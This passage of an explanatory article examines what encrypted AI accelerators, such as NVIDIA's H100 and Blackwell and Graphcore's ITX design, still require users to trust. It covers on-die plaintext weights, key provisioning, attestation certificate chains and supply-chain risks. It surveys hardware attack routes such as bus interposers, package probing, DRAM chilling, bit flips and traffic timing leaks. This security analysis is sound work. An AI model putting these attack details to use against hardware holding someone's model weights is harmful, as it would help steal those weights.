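# What encrypting AI accelerators still ask their users to trust: the compute die and its keys

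## What encryption protects and what must still be trusted

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres are the best-known kind. Many of the numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, the values produced by training, and anyone who copies the weights has a working copy of the model. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from MIT, lists a model's parameters among the assets that an attacker on the hardware would target.

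The accelerator's circuits sit on a piece of silicon called a die. A sealed package holds the die, often with memory chips and other dies. Large models do not fit in the die's small memories, so their weights stay in external memory. In most data-centre products, this is stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the package. In others, it is DRAM chips on the circuit board. The die fetches the weights block by block as its arithmetic units need them.

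A crypto engine, a circuit at the edge of the die, encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way in. A root of trust, a small processor with its own secret, starts the chip, checks its firmware and provides outsiders with evidence of the chip's integrity. These two parts let an accelerator join a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment meant to protect code and data from the people who operate the machine.

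### One set of weights, from the owner's server to the arithmetic units

Suppose a laboratory rents a machine with an NVIDIA H100 in somebody else's data centre. The laboratory keeps the weights on its own server in a file encrypted with a key it chose, the model key. Its staff can read the weights there, and so can anyone who breaks in and finds that key. The laboratory then sends the encrypted file over the network to the rented machine's disks, where the data-centre operator can store and copy it but not read the weights.

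The laboratory's software runs on the rented machine inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor (CPU) shields from the operator's own system software. The laboratory first checks remotely that the virtual machine and the accelerator are genuine, and then sends the model key, the order that NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also prescribes. The software decrypts the file, which puts plaintext weights on hardware that the laboratory does not own. When the weights leave the CPU for its memory chips, a crypto engine on the CPU encrypts them under a key unique to this virtual machine. The operator therefore sees ciphertext, but a party that controls the CPU die would see the weights.

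The weights next cross PCIe, the bus between CPU and accelerator. The accelerator cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again, under a session key it shares with the accelerator, and puts them in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the operator can access. The accelerator copies them from there and decrypts them. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the cipher as AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It attaches a tag to every message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects altered messages. Both ends also keep a counter, so a recorded message fails if an attacker resends it.

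An operator with a bus analyser therefore gets no weights at this point, but can still learn something from the traffic. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic of an H100 and found that most of the bookkeeping around its control commands was unencrypted. Large transfers on one path also took measurably longer than small ones, so timing reveals a transfer's size.

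On the H100, data is no longer encrypted once it reaches the GPU. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory, which on this chip is the HBM. The weights are unencrypted there and on the short wires between the HBM and the die. Access rules keep out the operator's software, and the package keeps out the operator's probes. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package from the threat model, the list of attacks a design is supposed to withstand, because such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. A trade article, Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads*, calls direct probing of HBM impractical. Both are judgements about practicality, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which attackers opened chips and tapped internal buses with fine probes, and other work that recovered a chip's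 whole design by stripping and photographing the chip layer by layer.

In every accelerator of this type, the weights finally pass through buffers and registers on the die and reach the multipliers unencrypted.

### The keys, and what each one is for

A memory key encrypts external memory. The die usually generates a new one at each start or session and does not need to share it, because the same crypto engine both writes and reads the data. The H100 has no such key for its HBM.

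A session key protects traffic between the virtual machine and the accelerator. They agree on it through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees the public values cannot compute that secret. Gu and colleagues count 44 working keys that the H100 and its driver derive from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out. Resetting the GPU wipes these keys.

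A Diffie-Hellman exchange does not verify who is on the other end, however, so the virtual machine might be talking to a program that imitates an H100 and writes every weight to disk. To rule this out, the chip needs a device identity key, a long-lived private key that no other chip has. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns this key into fuses on each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. This implies that copies exist outside the chip, at least briefly. Other designs store a random secret unique to each device and derive the identity key from it. In some, the chip generates the secret itself or derives it from physical variation in its circuits.

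The identity key alone does not prove that a device is genuine. A certificate authority (CA) vouches for it by signing a statement that the public key belongs to a genuine device. The CA's own key must be vouched for in the same way, and so on up the chain to a root certificate, which is signed with its own key. The relying party, meaning whoever checks the chain and acts on the result, has to accept that root in advance. The simplest chain has two certificates, the vendor's root and the device's, while the H100's has five.

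In remote attestation, the owner of the weights (the relying party) sends the device a random number. The device returns a signed report containing that number and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and settings. The number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The owner checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root, checks that the vendor has not revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with a list of expected values. If every check passes, the owner releases the model key. For an H100, the root certificate, the revocation service and the list of expected values all come from NVIDIA, which also wrote and signed the firmware.

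### Encrypted links and encrypted memory

Designs differ in whether the crypto engine covers external memory or only the links to other chips. Research addressed memory encryption first because it usually assumes, as Lee and colleagues describe, that an attacker can reach off-chip memory. That assumption is weaker for HBM, which sits in the same package as the compute die and has no exposed bus to tap. Lee and colleagues note that some GPU threat models therefore treat HBM as trusted, like the die itself. Most of the products are designed on that basis.

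The table covers NVIDIA's products, including what Gu and colleagues call the first commercial confidential GPU. Its sources are NVIDIA's release notes (2025), NVIDIA's later account of its Blackwell chips, and press reports for Vera Rubin.

| Product | Link to the host | Links between GPUs | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | HBM, plaintext |
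| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | HBM, no encryption listed |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | Single-GPU mode only as of August 2025 | DRAM outside the package, encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted across 72 GPUs | HBM, not specified |

The RTX PRO 6000 is the exception, and its memory chips sit on the board, where a probe can reach them. For Vera Rubin, VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the rack "encrypts every bus". That could include the wires to the HBM, but SiliconANGLE (2026) describes only encryption of data traveling between GPUs and CPUs, so the phrase is weak evidence that HBM traffic is encrypted. VentureBeat contrasts the rack with AMD's Helios, which it says prioritizes open interconnect standards, but it doesn't say what Helios encrypts.

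Older descriptions should also be read with care. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, attribute "memory encryption" to Hopper, which does not match what Gu and colleagues report about the GPU's own memory.

Link encryption probably came first partly because of speed. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin GPU has about 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth to its HBM and 3.6 over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, so a crypto engine in front of the HBM would have to handle about six times as much traffic as one on NVLink. Encrypting the links slows the system only slightly by comparison. In NVIDIA's own test, a large Qwen language model on B300 hardware lost between 1 and 7.5 per cent of its throughput with confidential computing on.

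### Who touches the chip before it reaches the data centre

All of this depends on the chip working as its designer intended and on nobody else holding the key. Many people handle both the chip and the key before a customer does.

| Stage | Who has access | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's engineers, suppliers of licensed circuit blocks and of design software | Every circuit, including the crypto engine and root of trust |
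| Tapeout (handover of the finished design) | The designer's release team, the foundry's intake staff | The complete layout |
| Fabrication | The foundry, which makes the die, and its mask makers | The layout and the wafers |
| Wafer test | The foundry or a test contractor | Working dies, through probe needles and test ports |
| Packaging | The packager, which assembles and often tests the packages | Bare dies, memory stacks and the wires between them |
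| Key provisioning | Whoever runs the programming equipment, and the CA | The device secret if it is made outside the chip, and the power to certify |
| Board assembly | A contract manufacturer | The sealed package, its power supply and its firmware storage |
| Deployment | The data-centre operator, technicians, repairers | The board, its buses and its power |

Key provisioning covers all the steps that give a chip its secret and a certificate for that secret. A vendor can write the secret at wafer test, after packaging, or later, and the timing determines whose facility the secret passes through. In key injection, equipment outside the chip generates the secret and writes it to the chip, so the operator of that equipment may be able to keep a copy.

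A chip's hardware can also change after it ships. An NVIDIA advisory describes a repair for some Hopper GPUs in which diagnostic software programs fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. The repair alters the hardware measurements that attestation checks, so attestation can then fail on a chip that nobody has tampered with. The relying party sees a mismatch and has to trust the vendor's explanation of the cause.

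Lee and colleagues say the risk of hardware trojans, malicious changes to a circuit, grows with the number of outside firms involved, and they single out licensed circuit blocks and contract foundries. A trojan usually consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger responds only to a rare event, so that ordinary functional testing never activates it, and the payload might then leak data or corrupt results. Vendors' assurances tend to start at a later stage of the supply chain. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, tell customers that they can detect any meaningful modification made during shipping, which begins after the foundry and the packager have finished.

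### The argument that encryption only moves the trust

The difficulty can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. To multiply by a weight, a circuit needs the weight's actual value.
2. While the model runs, plaintext weights therefore exist on the die, together with the keys that turn ciphertext into plaintext.
3. A party that controls the die can copy what is on it, and a party that holds a device's identity key can pose as that device and receive the weights itself.

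So whoever controls the die or its keys can defeat the encryption, however strong the cipher.

Cryptographic methods are a known exception to Premise 1. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on ciphertext, and secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees the inputs. Wang and Oswald write that TEEs perform better and are easier to deploy than either method, but that they require trust in the manufacturer and their security is harder to prove rigorously. Premise 1 still holds for the accelerators people use for large models, and the argument only requires that.

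Premise 3 leaves out some practical obstacles. A foundry that hides a circuit in the die still has to get the weights out past an operator who may be watching the network, and it may not know which customer will receive which chip. Someone who steals an identity key cannot decrypt traffic they recorded earlier, because each session's keys came from a fresh exchange. They have to insert themselves into the connection before the weights are sent. The conclusion is that these parties *can* defeat the encryption, but it doesn't cover how hard that would be or whether anyone would notice.

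Encryption also gives attackers a new target, the session key. Lee and colleagues note that a model's weights are far larger than a 128-bit or 256-bit key, and that thousands of arithmetic units working at once blur the power and radio signals an eavesdropper could measure. Many attacks on accelerators therefore recover only the model's architecture. A session key is much smaller and is used in a standard cipher whose every step is public, and an attacker who has it can decrypt the weights from a recording of the bus. But a designer can protect 256 bits far more heavily than hundreds of gigabytes.

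Lee and colleagues classify attackers by how far into the hardware they can reach. An off-chip attacker can reach only memory and buses. This attacker may chill a DRAM chip and read it in another machine, or flip chosen bits in it. In one experiment the paper cites, about 20 flips took at most 100 seconds, and a few well-chosen flips can be enough to ruin a model. Encryption with integrity checks counters these attacks on any memory or link it covers, although the pattern of memory addresses can still reveal a model's architecture. An on-chip attacker measures the die's power draw, disturbs its clock or opens the package. Encrypting links does not stop these attacks, and it adds keys that the attacker can try to extract. A manufacturing attacker changes the circuit before the owner of the weights sees the chip, which may well still hold a valid identity key and pass attestation.

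VentureBeat says that a platform like Vera Rubin lets customers replace contractual trust in cloud providers with cryptographic verification. Nertney acknowledges that a host that has completed secure boot has still "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors that they 'did the right thing'", and he offers attestation as the extra step. But attestation ultimately relies on a root certificate and a fused key, both of which come from the vendor.

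Encryption still shortens the list of parties that the owner of the weights must trust. An owner who ran unencrypted weights in a rented data centre already depended on the chip's designer, foundry and packager, as well as the data centre's operator and every technician with access to the room. Encryption removes most of the second group and adds only a few parties, mainly the people who provision and certify keys. The remaining parties matter more than before, because owners will now send weights to places where they would never have sent them unencrypted. It is unclear whether this really reduces the trust required or merely moves it to firms that the owner has even less chance of watching.

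## The case for trusting the vendor's die

Chip vendors and researchers who design secure accelerators would answer that the owner benefits from shifting trust to the vendor. Encryption shuts out people such as night technicians and repair shop workers, most of whom the owner can't name. The owner then depends mainly on one company, which sells the same product under its own name to all its customers. That company has more to lose than a technician who risks a job by copying a model, because if it were caught with a back door in one accelerator, it would have to explain it to every customer.

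The die is also harder to attack than a bus. An attacker can tap a bus with an interposer, a board that sits between the connector and the card and copies whatever passes. The machine keeps working, and the attacker can reuse the interposer on other machines. Probing the die requires opening the package, which may well destroy the chip. The chip also has to be running while the attacker probes it, because it loses the weights when it loses power.

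The risk of ruining a chip deters an attacker with one machine more than an attacker with thousands. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds (both figures are invented for the example). An attacker would then spend an average of $300,000 on chips for each success, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model. A foundry does not face this risk, because it can alter the circuit before the chip is packaged. The vendor can be held accountable only if somebody can find out what it did.

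Encryption also does not always remove the need to trust the memory supplier. The H100's HBM holds plaintext, so the owner still has to trust whoever made the memory and whoever put it into the package.

### Research designs that trust only the accelerator

NVIDIA's design needs a confidential virtual machine, so the owner has to trust the CPU's maker as well as the GPU's. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) removes the need to trust the CPU. Its accelerator runs commands from untrusted software on the host, but it has no instruction that outputs private data unencrypted.

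The manufacturer embeds a private key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A session then runs as follows:

1. The user fetches the public key and certificate from the chip and checks them.
2. The user and the chip agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The chip erases all earlier keys and data and picks a new memory key.
3. The user sends weights and inputs encrypted under the session key. The chip decrypts them, encrypts them again under the memory key and writes them to external memory. If the user wants integrity protection, the chip also hashes them.
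4. The host issues the computing instructions, and the chip keeps a hash of the sequence.
5. The chip encrypts the output under the session key. On request, it signs the hashes of the inputs, weights, outputs and instructions with its private key.

That signature lets the user verify that this particular chip ran the right model on the right input. An operator who swapped in a cheaper model or skipped a layer would produce the wrong hashes. But the signature doesn't cover anything else the chip did, so a die that ran the model correctly and also kept a copy of the weights would sign the same hashes.

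Users who only care about secrecy can turn the integrity checks off. A malicious host can then make the accelerator compute wrong results, but they will still be encrypted. Hua and colleagues treat the network's structure as public, and their threat model excludes attacks that measure power or radio emissions.

A prototype without integrity checks, built on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits a customer can reconfigure), lost at most 3.1 per cent of its speed on four image-recognition networks. Most of the loss came from the limited throughput of the encryption engines, and adding a fourth engine to the original three would cut the worst-case loss to 1.9 per cent. The FPGA had no secure way to attest its configuration remotely, so the prototype shows that the functions work but provides little evidence of how well they would resist an attacker.

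Memory encryption can cost far more than this, mostly because of bookkeeping. As Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, explain, a secure processor typically encrypts a block of memory by combining it with a pad:

ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES_k(address ‖ version)

Here k is the memory key, the address is the block's location, and the version number goes up each time the chip writes to that location. ‖ joins the address and version number end to end. The same pair of address and version number must never occur twice under one key, because two blocks encrypted with the same pad reveal where their plaintexts differ.

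A general-purpose CPU can write anywhere in memory at any time, so it has to store a version number for every block. Intel's SGX, an early TEE for CPUs, stores a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11 per cent to storage and traffic. An attacker could put back an old block along with its old version number. To catch this, the CPU maintains a tree of hashes over the version numbers and keeps the root on the die.

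A neural-network accelerator moves data in large chunks and in a fairly regular order. In MgX, the accelerator computes each version number from a few counters on the die, such as how many inputs it has processed and how often it has updated the weights, so it stores no version numbers off the die and needs no tree. Authentication tags are the only extra data left in memory, and one tag can cover a whole chunk. Hua and colleagues report an overhead below 1 per cent for both training and inference, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for the general-purpose schemes.

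These results only somewhat weaken the claim that encrypting an accelerator's memory is too slow. The networks were small by current standards, and the GuardNN simulations used DDR4 memory, which is far slower than HBM. Higher bandwidth requires more encryption engines, and each one takes up space on the die.

Both designs depend on a unique private key in every chip and a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. Under the GuardNN threat model, the manufacturer must embed the key securely, but the model does not specify how.

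### What "trusted manufacturer" has to cover

*SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) is more explicit about the manufacturer. It lets customers who distrust one another share an accelerator. It gives each customer separate queues, erases secrets from on-chip memory after use, and evens out memory traffic so that an observer can't tell one layer of a network from another. The defences slow the accelerator by about 4 to 35 per cent, depending on which ones a customer selects.

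Banerjee and colleagues assume that a trusted manufacturer supplies all the hardware, and write that this "ensures the platform is free from any hardware trojans". But a customer's trust can't keep trojans out of a circuit. They are assuming that there are none, and the rest of the paper depends on that assumption.

The paper lists 14 vulnerabilities, none of which is a dishonest manufacturer. The underlying platform handles five of them with measures such as attestation and isolation, all of which depend on the hardware working as designed. SESAME's own circuits handle six more. A trojan could skip erasing secrets for one chosen customer, and tests of the chip's normal behaviour would not detect it.

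The FPGA prototype relies on the same assumption. At boot, it checks a hash of the bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that this file contains no trojan. A matching hash shows that the file is the expected one, but not that the file or the FPGA's silicon is free of trojans.

These papers are about memory and sharing, and every design has to assume something. GuardNN also requires a trusted manufacturer to both design and fabricate the chip. But when a designer hires a foundry, "the manufacturer" is at least two companies, and the customer usually has a contract with only one of them.

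### Inside NVIDIA's root of trust

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its confidential computing but few specifications, so much of the detail comes from outsiders. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together the H100's design from patents, a conference talk and a forum post. They also modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record what it exchanged with the GPU. Their 2026 paper revises and extends that work.

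Three small processors on the die do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) boots early and checks the firmware that follows.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and negotiates session keys with the virtual machine.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region of GPU memory and wipes it between customers. According to NVIDIA's patents, it also produces the attestation reports.

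On some boards, an external security chip checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot code, which is fixed in the silicon, checks it too. The driver then tells the FSP where to find a first piece of GSP firmware and supplies its signature. The FSP verifies the signature and lets the code run, and that code verifies and loads the GSP's main firmware. The GSP then starts SEC2. An operator can overwrite the GPU's firmware storage, but the chip is meant to run only code NVIDIA has signed.

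In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region that can take up about 90 per cent of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94 per cent in normal mode to 0.02 per cent in confidential mode, but the host could still read 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do, and the team asked it to do so.

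The device identity key sits in fuses that, according to the patents, only SEC2 can read. The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate key, which it derives from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for that attestation key. Gu and colleagues found that the report contains 64 records, each with one hash.

The verifier, the program that checks the report, uses the driver and firmware versions in it to select lists of expected values, which have their own certificate chains. It also uses a local copy of the root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, because a compromised driver could supply a false root. A valid report is therefore good evidence about firmware and settings, although whether a compromised machine can pass off a report from an uncompromised GPU as its own is a separate problem.

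The attestation report doesn't show whether anyone has opened the package. In 2025, Gu and colleagues called opening it to probe the HBM "highly impractical in real-world scenarios" and gave this as the reason the H100 doesn't encrypt that memory. Their 2026 paper is more cautious, but neither version includes an estimate of the cost. An attacker who managed to open the package could presumably then boot the GPU as usual and pass attestation, because removing the lid doesn't change any firmware hashes.

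### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell keeps the same basic arrangement. NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into the GPU during manufacturing and that the key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". This claim covers the key once it is inside the GPU, but not the equipment that wrote it there. It is also hard to reconcile with the Hopper patents, in which SEC2, a processor that runs firmware, has access to the key. Perhaps a fixed circuit uses the key on SEC2's behalf, but NVIDIA's description doesn't make this clear.

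The boot order may also have changed. On Hopper, the FSP starts the GSP. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver code that SEC2 can start it on Blackwell, and they think NVIDIA is consolidating the early security work in SEC2.

A bigger change, Trusted I/O, is still on its way. It would let a GPU read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly once the virtual machine has attested it, with the PCIe hardware encrypting the traffic. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to introduce it, but they report, based on the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, that Hopper and Blackwell both still use the bounce buffer. Linux added initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026.

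Trusted I/O should make it harder for software to leave something unencrypted by mistake, but it also requires users to trust the die more. Today a malicious GPU can steal only the data that the virtual machine sends it. With Trusted I/O, it could also read the virtual machine's private memory.

For the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* introduces signed reports for the NVLink 6 switch chip and for network cards such as the ConnectX-9. Its list of devices doesn't include the Rubin GPU, so a customer can't assume that the GPU's keys and certificates work the same way.

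### Who can certify a chip

A device certificate is only as trustworthy as the control over the key that signed it. NVIDIA is unusually open about that control for one component, the switch tray, which holds the chips that connect GPUs across a rack. The tray contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs reports about the software the tray has booted. The table compares the TPM's certificates, as NVIDIA describes them, with the H100's, as Gu and colleagues reconstructed them.

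| Position in the chain | Switch-tray TPM | H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's identity root CA | NVIDIA's root certificate |
| Below the root | TPM identity CA, held at NVIDIA's headquarters | Model certificate |
| Issuer of device certificates | CAs for the provisioning facilities | NVIDIA's Provisioner CA |
| Device | Attestation key in the TPM, which signs reports | Device identity key in fuses |
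| Derived from firmware | None listed | Attestation key, which signs reports |

NVIDIA notes that "multiple instances exist for each manufacturing facility" of the CAs that certify individual trays, so the power to declare a tray genuine seems to extend to the factories. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four issuing CAs that look like the equivalents for the "VR NVL" switch tray, where VR presumably stands for Vera Rubin. They are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, and the gaps suggest that NVIDIA has created or reserved others. The numbers might stand for factories or production lines, but the list doesn't explain them.

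The GPU has a separate certificate chain. The H100 stores the certificates for its identity and attestation keys, and the driver supplies the three certificates above them. The Provisioner CA signs the certificate for the fused key, so it does for the GPU what the factory CAs do for the tray. Gu and colleagues don't report where NVIDIA keeps that CA's key, or whether each factory has one, though it would be reasonable to guess that NVIDIA runs the CA in a similar way to the factory CAs.

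Giving each factory its own CA lets a production line keep certifying devices when its connection to headquarters fails. If one factory's key leaks, NVIDIA can revoke that CA alone, though it might hesitate because this would also invalidate all the certificates the CA had issued to genuine devices. Another drawback is that more people work near a key that can make a fake device pass as genuine.

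NVIDIA states that in the switch systems of its GB200 racks, each identity key exists only inside the part that holds it, and every certificate chain leads up to an NVIDIA CA. For the external security chips, NVIDIA (2026) does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. It does let customers load their own certificate chains into spare slots on the ConnectX-9 network card. A customer could inspect a card on arrival, certify it, and from then on check it against its own CA, though the silicon would still be NVIDIA's.

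### Closed firmware and the vendors' reply

However, outsiders can't check most of this. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor produces the attestation report. It is SEC2 according to the patents and the FSP according to a 2023 NVIDIA talk, while the certificate for the fused key corresponds to the GSP's boot code. The researchers conclude that the choice between SEC2 and the FSP makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is true for somebody who already trusts the die, but anyone still deciding might want to know which processor can use the die's most valuable secret.

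Owners of weights face a more serious gap. Gu and colleagues assessed the protection of six paths for traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The weights travel on the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The team put a question mark under both confidentiality and integrity for this path because NVIDIA keeps the relevant parts of CUDA closed. They saw the software fetch suitable keys and call encryption functions, and inferred that the weights are encrypted on the way, but they labelled this inference as speculation.

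Vendors reply that customers don't need to read the firmware, because the chip runs only signed code, the attestation report identifies the version, and the vendor can revoke a version or device that turns out to be bad. NVIDIA has also open-sourced its kernel driver and attestation tools, which run on the customer's side. Keeping the rest secret makes attacks harder. NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware among the protections it added in the generations before Hopper, along with countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip a check.

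Provisioning is at least partly documented. NVIDIA (2023) runs a public site for its device certificates, called Device Identity Services, with root and intermediate certificates, a revocation service and a page for reporting a compromise. The front page also has an entry for certificate policies.

Parts of this reply are convincing. If customers all check their GPUs against the same list of expected hashes, NVIDIA can't easily slip special firmware to one of them unless it also sends that customer a special list. Customers could guard against this by comparing lists. NVIDIA also appears to keep improving the design. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key that had other uses, and newer drivers use a dedicated key.

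But a signature shows who approved the firmware and a hash shows which version it is, and neither shows what the firmware does. Encrypting the firmware keeps out researchers as well as attackers, and outside scrutiny does change conclusions. In 2025, Gu and colleagues found that the host could tamper with SEC2's command queue, but they dismissed this as a way to make the GPU stop working, which the threat model doesn't cover. In 2026, the same team reexamined it and counted it as a partial loss of integrity. They could do this because the driver code was open, but nobody outside NVIDIA can examine the firmware on the other side of the queue in the same way.

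A vendor could fix much of this by publishing its firmware and letting auditors watch its provisioning lines, which would make it accountable for its own work. It still couldn't vouch for a die that another company fabricated unless it could check the finished die.

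## The case for trusting the designer but not the factory

The British company Graphcore designs AI accelerators, but TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and other firms may test the chips and mount them on boards. With key injection, one of those firms would handle each chip's unique device secret (UDS). Engineers at Microsoft and Graphcore devised a way to provision an accelerator so that neither the factories nor Graphcore see the secret. The owner of the weights still has to trust Graphcore to design a circuit without backdoors, sign only firmware without backdoors, and certify only genuine devices.

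In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which they built into the GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The GC200 has about 900 megabytes of memory on the die. Encrypted weights arrive over PCIe, and crypto engines on the die decrypt them on their way into that memory. The security circuits take up less than 1 per cent of the chip. ITX lengthened a training run for a 110-layer image-recognition network by 3 per cent, from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds.

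The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the circuit board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). The threat model assumes that "attackers control the manufacturing and assembly process after tapeout". These attackers can interfere when the factory loads the CCU's firmware, when the CCU gets its secret, and when somebody collects its public keys for certification.

### How DICE derives keys

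ITX uses a variant of the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard from the Trusted Computing Group. DICE limits the damage from bad firmware. If every program on a chip could read the UDS, an attacker would need only one flawed firmware version to steal it, and no update could repair the chip's identity afterwards.

Under DICE, only the first code that runs after a reset can read the UDS. Before this code starts the next program, it hashes that program and combines the hash with the UDS. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* gives the simplest version, which comes to a single calculation:

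CDI = HMAC(UDS, hash of the next program)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, in this case the UDS. Its output, the compound device identifier (CDI), is also secret. The first code then erases the UDS from working memory, blocks access to it until the next reset, and passes only the CDI to the next program. That program can use its CDI in the same way to derive a secret for the program after it.

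A program that has its CDI can't compute the UDS from it. Changing one byte of the program changes its hash, its CDI and every key derived from that CDI. If an attacker exploits a bug in version 1 of some firmware to steal its CDI, the chip will still compute a new CDI for version 2, which the attacker can't work out without the UDS.

### From an empty microcontroller to a certified device

Vaswani and colleagues give an example of how a production line would provision ITX. They don't report that any factory has used it. The steps are:

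1. Graphcore generates a random secret for each batch of CCUs and puts it in the primary bootloader, the first of the CCU's firmware to run. It derives a signing key from the secret and keeps only the public half, which it certifies for that batch.
2. Graphcore encrypts the firmware and loads the decryption key into a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The board manufacturer receives the encrypted firmware and the HSM.
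3. At the factory, the CCU sends the HSM a certificate. The HSM checks it and encrypts the firmware key so that only this CCU can read it. The CCU decrypts and installs the firmware, so the factory handles only ciphertext.
4. On first boot, the primary bootloader takes a UDS from the CCU's hardware random number generator and stores it in flash memory. It permanently blocks all other firmware from reading it.
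5. The primary bootloader checks Graphcore's signature on a secondary bootloader and gives it two secrets derived from the UDS. The secondary bootloader uses them to derive the keys in the table below.
6. The board tester collects two certificate signing requests, which are messages containing a public key for a CA to certify. The tester also sends the CCU a fresh random number (a nonce), and the CCU returns it in a manifest signed with the batch's key.
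7. Graphcore checks the requests, the manifest's signature and the nonce. If they are all correct, it issues certificates for the card and platform identity keys.

| Key | Derived from | Changes when | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | UDS | Never | Identifies the card and certifies new platform keys |
| Platform identity key | UDS and hash of the secondary bootloader | The secondary bootloader changes | Certifies the attestation key |
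| Attestation key | The secondary bootloader's CDI and hash of the main firmware | Either program changes | Signs attestation reports |

ITX uses on-die key generation, though on the CCU's die rather than the accelerator's. The H100's keys seem to have existed outside the chip for a time, but in ITX there is never a copy of the keys that a factory worker could steal or a court could demand.

The batch secret is used to detect swapped chips. Encrypting the firmware keeps it confidential, but a factory worker could still replace the CCU with an identical microcontroller running different firmware. The replacement could generate a UDS, send it to the worker and produce certificate requests that look normal. But it couldn't sign the manifest without the batch secret, and replaying a manifest from a genuine chip would fail because the nonce would be wrong.

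Every CCU in a batch contains the same batch secret, so an attacker who extracts it from one chip can impersonate the others. Smaller batches would limit the damage. Vaswani and colleagues don't say whether the manifest includes the card's public key. If it doesn't, a dishonest tester could take a valid manifest from a genuine board and submit it with a request to certify a different key.

Step 3 also requires the CCU to have a private key and a certificate before Graphcore's firmware is installed. Presumably STMicroelectronics, which makes the microcontroller, puts them there. Anyone who kept a copy of that key could decrypt the firmware and find the batch secret, so ITX still depends on another company's key provisioning.

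### What Graphcore can still do without the secret

Graphcore never learns the UDS, but it could still impersonate a device. It could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and have its own CA certify the public key as belonging to a genuine card.

Graphcore could also steal a real card's identity key through firmware. It signs the secondary bootloader, which derives the key from a secret it receives, and a malicious version could send the key out. Vaswani and colleagues describe a related attack, in which a malicious secondary bootloader uses the key to certify a false firmware version. They propose keeping the key inside the primary bootloader, which nobody can update, but the prototype leaves this out to keep the primary bootloader simple.

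Generating keys on the die therefore protects against theft from Graphcore more than against dishonesty by Graphcore. A thief who breaks into its provisioning records finds public keys and certificates. If Graphcore instead injected secrets and recorded them, the thief could use those records to impersonate every device listed. To misuse its position, Graphcore would have to sign something new, which would create a file that somebody might find.

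Updates are harder for Graphcore because it doesn't know the UDS. A new secondary bootloader changes the platform identity key, and Graphcore can't compute the new key to certify it. Instead, the card identity key signs a certificate for the new platform key, and the relying party checks it along with a separate update certificate that gives the hash of the approved bootloader.

The paper's main text assigns the update certificates to the manufacturer, but the appendix assigns them to the cloud provider. The CCU runs only bootloaders that Graphcore has signed, but a cloud provider that controls these certificates could expose renters to a known flaw by continuing to approve an old version.

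### Altered silicon and exposed wires

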